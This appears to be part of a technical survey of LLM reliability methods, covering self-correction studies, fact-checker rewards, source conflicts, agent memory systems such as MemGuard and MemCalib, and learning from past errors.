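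Requiring two checkers to agree reduces wrong approvals but leaves more claims unconfirmed. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could trace the numbers in papers by AI research agents back to the records of their experiments. The model approved 102 numbers, of which 91 were traceable. When an ordinary matching program also had to approve them, 52 numbers passed and 51 were traceable, but those 51 were only 54% of all the traceable numbers. The paper recommends sending the remaining numbers to a person, because an untraced number may still be right. Some courts may require human checks anyway. According to GauntletScore, in September 2026 the US appeals court for the Tenth Circuit proposed that a person verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI.

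### Self-correction without evidence

Asking the model to review its own answer would take less work than checking it against sources. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and common-sense questions. The model answered each question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, up to twice. In another version, the researchers used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

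| | First answer | After two reviews | With known answers as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without outside help, accuracy fell in every row. The large drop for GPT-3.5 on common-sense questions probably comes partly from the review instruction, which may push the model to choose a different option.

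The gains in the last column are weak evidence that the model can find its own errors. GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the common-sense questions wrong. Each question has five options, so two more guesses among the options it had not yet tried would have corrected half of these errors, a gain of 12.1 points compared with the actual gain of 13.9.

Having several copies of a model criticise one another also didn't help when compared with a majority vote over the same number of answers. On the maths problems, a debate that used nine answers scored 83.0%, while a majority vote scored 88.2%.

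Some reported effects of self-correction come from formatting. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, point out that tests usually extract a final answer with a program and count an unreadable answer as wrong. If a model reasons correctly but runs out of space before it writes its choice, a review gives it another chance to write it. Accuracy then rises, although the model may not have changed its mind. The researchers divide the change in accuracy into three parts:

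total change = changes where both answers were readable + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

A review raised Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on MMLU by 14.5 points. About a fifth of the first answers had been unreadable, and only 0.8 points of the gain came from questions where both the first and reviewed answers were readable.

Formatting can also make self-correction look harmful. On GSM8K, having Qwen3.5 4B review its own answers lowered its accuracy by 6.8 points under instructions that often left answers unfinished, and formatting accounted for 6.5 of those points. With better instructions and more space, the review raised accuracy by 1.0 point.

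A model might also change its answer while fixing the format. To test this, the researchers kept the models' existing reasoning and forced them to end it with an allowed answer. The 14.5-point gain on MMLU shrank to 5.3 points, so formatting explains most of the gain but perhaps not all. Across the six tests where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, forcing an allowed answer closed between 55% and 85% of the gap between the total change and the part from readable answers.

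Reviews brought small but real gains on TriviaQA for two of the models. For the smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, reviews changed many more answers, usually for the worse. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters. Formatting may also explain some of the harm that Huang and colleagues measured, but without its effect, self-review mostly makes no difference, so there is still little reason to rely on it.

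### Using a fact-checker as a reward

A developer can also use a fact-checker during training, so that the model makes fewer false claims to begin with. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH). The model writes a response, splits it into atomic facts, rates how informative each fact is, and checks whether outside sources support it. Training turns these assessments into separate rewards for the tokens that express each fact.

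GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a false claim about Mount Everest can be rewarded when the final answer is right. RLFH could penalise the false claim and still reward the true ones. Wen and colleagues report that RLFH reduced hallucination on two question-answering tests and on biographies. Using the model as its own judge removes the need for a second model, but the model may misread the evidence in the same way when judging as when writing.

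A reward based on web searches doesn't always help. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, a VeriScore reward improved two of the four models and made the other two slightly worse.

The design of the reward affects how much the model writes. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, a biography with 14 supported claims out of 20 earns 0.70, and a single sentence with only supported claims earns 1. Training would then favour very short answers. RLFH counteracts this by also rewarding informativeness.

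The reward can also favour claims that are easy to verify. Suppose each supported claim earns 1 point, each unsupported claim loses 1 point, and the model can include or omit a claim that has a 90% chance of being true. For simplicity, assume that the checker never marks a false claim as supported.

| Subject | Chance that the checker finds support for a true claim | Chance that this claim earns a point | Average reward |
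|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 95% | 85.5% | +0.71 |
| Obscure | 50% | 45% | −0.10 |

The model is equally reliable in both cases, but training encourages it to include the claim about the well-known subject and leave out the other, which could add to popularity bias. The arithmetic shows only the incentive, and the effect on real models depends on how often the checker misses evidence. In the VeriScore audit, annotators disagreed with 35% of the "unsupported" labels, which gives some reason for concern.

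A developer could penalise only contradicted claims and give no reward or penalty when the checker finds nothing. That would avoid penalising true claims about obscure subjects, but it would also leave invented claims unpenalised when no source contradicts them.

### When a source contradicts the model

A source that a system finds may disagree with the model's parametric knowledge. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two causes of such conflicts. The model should follow the source if the world has changed since training, but reject it if it contains misinformation. Xu and colleagues argue that current remedies work poorly because they don't distinguish between these cases.

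Models make both kinds of error. Mallen and colleagues' PopQA results give rough rates for GPT-3. When it was wrong from memory but the retrieved passage contained the right answer, it still answered wrongly about a quarter of the time. When it was right from memory but the passage lacked the answer, it switched to a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. GPT-3 is old, but Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 81.0% to 38.1% with poor passages, which suggests that newer models can be misled too.

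Studies disagree on whether models generally rely more on their memory or on the source. According to Xu and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models relied too much on memory, while Chen and colleagues (2022) found that they mostly followed the source. Longpre and colleagues replaced names in a single document, which can make the text incoherent, whereas Chen and colleagues supplied several documents. NQ-Swap, one of the tests used to evaluate CoDA, may also contain incoherent text.

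A source can mislead even if everything in it is true. RARR started with a correct statement that *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988, then found a page advertising the series on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats. It changed NBC to MeTV but kept the original dates.

Comparing dates can help with outdated sources. In *CAAFC* (2026), language models choose the stronger of two pieces of evidence by how recent each is and how directly it addresses the claim. When the models all agreed, their choice almost always matched the choice of most human annotators, with a kappa of 0.979, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The cases where they disagreed were probably harder, so this figure may overstate how well the method works overall. *Retrieved but Not Read* found that opening the page instead of relying on search snippets also helps.

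False sources are harder to detect because they may be recent and directly relevant. Models also tend to favour the answer that appears most often in the documents, according to a study cited by Xu and colleagues, so ten copies of one false report can outweigh a single accurate one. GauntletScore's method addresses this by counting evidence with a shared origin only once. The dissertation *Towards Reliable Agentic LLMs* found that many models became more robust to corrupted references when instructed to cross-check their references.

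A system can also show the user both the answer from the model's memory and the answer from the sources, and let the user decide. This is useful when the user can investigate further, but an agent booking a hotel has to act on one answer. RARR lets a developer restrict the search to trusted sources, but these can also be wrong, as can notes that an agent saved itself.

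## MemGuard: when an agent's own memory misleads it

RARR checks answers against sources that other people wrote, but language agents also rely on notes they wrote themselves. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent needs a memory system to carry information from one conversation to the next. Such a system works in four steps, and each can introduce errors:

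1. **Write.** After a conversation, a language model writes short statements about it, such as "The user's conference starts on 12 May". It may leave out something important or write something that nobody said.
2. **Update.** The system compares new statements with those already in the store. If the conference moves to 19 May and the system misses the connection, the old date stays.
3. **Retrieve.** When a question arrives, the system finds the entries closest to it in meaning. The entry that matters may rank too low.
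4. **Answer.** The model may misread the entries it receives, or give them too much or too little weight.

A wrong note can do more damage than a wrong answer, because the system may retrieve it many times.

### Which step goes wrong

Most tests of memory systems mark only the final answer, so they can't show where an error began. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested writing memories, updating them and answering questions separately. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 imaginary users, with about 15,000 labelled facts to remember and 3,467 questions. In one example, a user who used to dislike parrots has become fascinated by them, but the system saves "Dislikes parrots". The assistant in these conversations sometimes mentions false details that the user never confirms, and the system should not save them.

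| | Facts saved | Accuracy of saved entries | Correct updates | Missed updates | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Zep | not available | not available | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |

Nearly all the failed updates were omissions, and fewer than 2% of updates introduced false information. That low rate is weak evidence of reliability, because a system can't wrongly update a fact it never saved.

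Saving more facts also means saving more errors. When the researchers added irrelevant conversation, up to about a million tokens per user, Mem0 saved only 3.2% of the facts. MemOS saved 81.9%, but the accuracy of its entries fell to 43.8%. Even in the shorter conversations, MemOS ignored only 45% of the assistant's false details, compared with 81% for Memobase, which saves much less.

HaluMem and MemOS share several authors, so MemOS's lead needs independent confirmation. The users are also simulated, and GPT-4o did the grading, though human annotators judged 95.7% of the material correct in a sample of 700 conversations.

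### One remark in two kinds of store

*MemGuard* (Ha, Kim et al., 2026) attributes many memory errors to storing different kinds of information together. It distinguishes lasting facts, single events, and rules or routines. For example, an agent's memory might contain the fact that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, a record of a friend taking ibuprofen for a headache and feeling better, and a rule to recommend common painkillers for headaches. All three are relevant when a user with a headache asks about ibuprofen, but only the fact contains the warning. If the other two rank higher, the model may recommend the drug without mentioning asthma.

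A memory system can also turn an event into a false general claim. In another of the paper's examples, a user mentions being stressed at work lately, and the system saves "User has anxiety disorder". The table continues this example with invented details, assuming that the typed system works as intended.

| | One shared store | Separate stores |
|---|---|---|
| March: the user mentions stress at work | Saves "User has anxiety disorder" | Saves an event: "In March, the user said work had been stressful" |
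| June: the user says work is calm again | Adds a note about work but keeps the diagnosis | Adds another event with its own date |
| December: the user asks about taking a demanding job | Retrieves the diagnosis, and the model advises against the job | Retrieves both events, and the model can tell that the stress passed |

MemGuard's model splits each conversation into single statements and gives each one a date and one of the three labels. It then rereads the conversation for anything it missed. Each label has its own store, and MemGuard compares a new statement with up to 20 similar entries in the matching store, then adds the statement, updates an old entry or skips the statement. Because updates stay within one store, an event can't overwrite a fact. Links such as "supports" and "contradicts" connect related entries across the stores.

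When a question arrives, the model estimates how useful each store is likely to be and divides 20 entries among them. With weights of 0.6 for facts, 0.3 for events and 0.1 for rules, the system retrieves 12, 6 and 2 entries. It then follows their links to other entries, ranks the results by similarity to the question, and keeps the top 20.

The labels alone wouldn't prevent the false diagnosis, because a model that invented the disorder could label it a lasting fact. Preventing it depends on the model following MemGuard's instructions to record only what the speaker stated or clearly implied. The labels can also be wrong. In a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4.1-mini's labels matched a human's 89% of the time.

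Ha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 trace 300 wrong answers from existing systems to find where the errors arose. When the conversation contained no answer and the system should have abstained, GPT-5.2 attributed 97.7% of the errors to the memory-writing step. The procedure makes such a high figure almost inevitable, because it attributes an error to writing whenever any entry in the store could have produced the answer, and every retrieved entry is also in the store. The result for questions that did have an answer is more informative, because the procedure checks the retrieved entries first. GPT-5.2 attributed 63.8% of those errors to retrieval.

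### Better notes, but not always better answers

The table compares MemGuard with the best result on each measure from the six earlier systems tested on HaluMem. Those systems used GPT-4o. MemGuard used GPT-4.1-mini in the main test and GPT-4o on a random 20% of the material.

| | Best earlier system | MemGuard, GPT-4.1-mini | MemGuard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts saved | 74.1% | 90.5% | 82.4% |
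| Accuracy of saved entries | 61.9% | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| Correct updates | 62.1% | 70.8% | 66.4% |
| Right answers | 67.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| Hallucinated answers | 15.2% | 16.3% | 16.9% |

Ha and colleagues report that MemGuard improves reliability, meaning the accuracy of saved entries, by up to 28.27%. In their results, the gain is 27.7 percentage points, and only 12.7 when MemGuard uses the same model as the other systems. They call the main comparison conservative because GPT-4o is the stronger model, but MemGuard's entries were more accurate with GPT-4.1-mini than with GPT-4o.

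MemGuard stored better memories than MemOS but answered fewer questions correctly, even with GPT-4o. According to the paper, MemGuard controls what the model receives but not how the model uses it.

The MemGuard paper also reports that MemGuard retrieves up to 5.8 times fewer tokens than earlier methods. That figure compares its 1,250 tokens per question with 7,244 for A-Mem, which keeps all its notes in one linked store. MemGuard retrieved 21% fewer tokens than MemOS, which retrieved 1,589, but more than Mem0 and Supermemory.

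On LoCoMo, which tests memory for long conversations, MemGuard and MemOS both averaged 75.8% with GPT-4o-mini. But only MemGuard's average includes questions that can't be answered from the conversation, on which it scored 90%. It scored between 51% and 77% on the other kinds of question, so its average would be lower without the unanswerable ones. On LongMemEval, a similar test, MemGuard scored 60.0% and MemOS 77.8%.

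MemGuard's clearest strength is abstaining on unanswerable questions, where A-Mem scored only 69%. Retrieving more entries made it more accurate overall but less likely to abstain when it should.

The researchers also removed parts of the system. These results use GPT-4.1-mini.

| | LoCoMo | PerLTQA | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MemGuard | 77.3% | 79.4% | 73.5% |
| Without links | 75.5% | 74.2% | 70.5% |
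| Without links or a choice of stores | 68.8% | 69.7% | 60.8% |
| A-Mem | 59.6% | 80.6% | 62.3% |

Without links or a way to choose between stores, MemGuard did worse than A-Mem on two of the three tests. Dividing the notes by type seems to help mainly when the system can also choose which type to search.

MemGuard needs no human labels or stronger model, but it calls a language model several times to save a conversation and again to choose stores for each question. *AMA* (2026) adds a check after retrieval, in which a model called the Judge removes irrelevant entries and looks for conflicts between the rest and the user's latest message. The Judge then passes the entries on, searches again or starts refreshing the memory. This could catch an outdated conference date if the user mentions the new one.

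### Too much influence or too little

A note can be true and relevant and still affect an answer too much or too little. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCalib*, measure both errors. For each question, every statement in memory has one of three proper levels of influence:

- **Ignore (0):** it should leave no trace in the answer.
- **Bound (1):** it should affect only a limited part of the answer.
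- **Control (2):** it should determine a main conclusion, constraint or recommendation.

Suppose a user with a nut allergy asks for a dinner recipe. The allergy should have level 2, a preference for quick recipes level 1 and an old holiday in Spain level 0. The model insists on a Spanish dish because of the holiday, and the dish contains nuts, with a nut-free version mentioned in passing. The holiday has level 2 instead of 0, so over-use O is 2. The allergy has level 1 instead of 2, so under-use U is 1. The score is

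0.5^(O + U) = 0.5³ = 0.125

and a perfect answer would score 1.

The test contains 1,500 examples from health, coding and general assistance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged how the answers used each statement, and a human annotator agreed with 96.7% of 150 sampled judgments.

| | Every statement used correctly | At least one over-used | At least one under-used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 53.3% | 35.8% |
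| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.0% | 68.3% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.3% | 50.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 12.2% | 80.2% | 31.1% |

Of the nine models tested, only Qwen3 8B under-used memory more often than it over-used it. The larger Qwen model under-used it half as often but over-used it much more, so it did worse overall.

The first column is a strict measure. If an example had ten statements and a model handled each correctly 88% of the time, it would get all ten right only 28% of the time. The models also answered without generating any reasoning first, which may have lowered their scores. The researchers added irrelevant statements to the memories, so the over-use rates may not match those in ordinary use.

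### Training a model to use its notes

Training can reduce one of these errors by increasing the other. Cao and colleagues found this with GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A recipe that rightly avoids nuts but wrongly insists on a Spanish dish gets a single combined signal. Their method, MemCalib-RL, separates the signals:

1. A judge model compares the proper and actual level of each statement. With three levels of each, there are nine possible combinations, and each has its own reward.
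2. For one combination at a time, the system removes the relevant statements from the input and recalculates the probability of every token in the same answer. If "paella" becomes much less likely without the holiday, the holiday was influencing that word.
3. If the model over-used the holiday, the system moves more of the penalty to such words. Suppose five words in a 100-word answer depend equally on the holiday and the rest don't depend on it. If each word is one token, moving the whole penalty makes it 20 times its average size on those five and zero elsewhere, so the average doesn't change.

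Under-use of a memory is harder to locate because the missing content has no tokens to penalise. The method instead looks for words that the model wrote even though the memory made them less likely. In the allergy example, these could be the nuts in the ingredients.

Cao and colleagues report that MemCalib-RL gave the best overall results on three models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, balanced the two errors better than GRPO, and also improved results on another test, RPEval. Training with MemCalib-RL requires 13,500 examples with labelled levels and a judge model to assess the answers. Language models wrote the labels, and people reviewed only trial batches during development.

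### Rules for what an agent may do next

A store can also guide an agent's actions. *KnowAgent* (2024) gives an agent a list of possible actions and rules about which may follow which. In a simulated kitchen, for example, a rule could require the agent to open the fridge before taking an egg from it. The system adds the rules to the prompt as text, and the model plans a sequence of actions. The model then improves through repeated training on its own plans.

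The rules are meant to prevent plans that can't work, such as taking the egg through a closed door. They don't help if the agent's notes wrongly place the egg in the fridge. A model can also break the rules in its prompt, so a program that blocked forbidden actions would be a stronger safeguard. In Qiao and colleagues' comparison, KnowAgent did slightly worse than an agent trained by trial and error without such rules.

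Someone has to define the actions and rules for each kind of task. *Agent Planning with World Knowledge Model* (2024) reduces this work by training a separate model on a language model's own summaries of knowledge about the whole task and the current situation. However, a mistaken summary can become a rule.

### A memory of past errors

Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models gain little from reviewing their answers without outside help. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*, Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) provide that help through Contrastive Reflection Memory, a record of the model's earlier mistakes.

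To build the memory, the model answers each training question several times. If any attempt is right, the system saves a correct one as an example. If all are wrong, a stronger model explains the mistake, writes a correct solution and states a general principle. It also shortens the wrong answer so that the error stands out. The system checks each new solution against the question's known answer and discards the entry if the solution is wrong.

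The model answers each new question and compares its answer with similar entries in memory. It starts again if it finds an error or its uncertainty is above a threshold. The new attempt uses the entries but not the old answer, so the model is less likely to repeat faulty reasoning.

The table gives average accuracy on nine tests, including mathematics, common sense and law. In these tests, the researchers used the known answers to decide when to try again.

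| | Best of three attempts | Reflexion, three rounds | Error memory, one new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 73.3% | 75.9% |

Reflexion has the model write comments on its failed attempts and try again. Known answers help all three methods by limiting retries to errors, so the model can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. But a model did better with the error memory and one extra attempt than with three attempts and no memory, so the memory's entries must have helped. On the legal questions, though, GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% with the memory and 85.3% with Reflexion.

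Li and colleagues report that the method also beats earlier ones when the model has to find its own errors. A simpler version, which shows the model the entries before its first answer, raised GPT-3.5's average from 61.2% to 66.0%. Saved correct solutions alone raised it to 65.0%, so the record of mistakes added only about a point.

The stronger model was GPT-5 mini, which is far more capable than GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the benefit therefore comes from GPT-5 mini's knowledge, and the developer of a leading model would have no stronger model to use. The training questions also need known answers, which are much easier to find for school mathematics than for an agent's everyday work.
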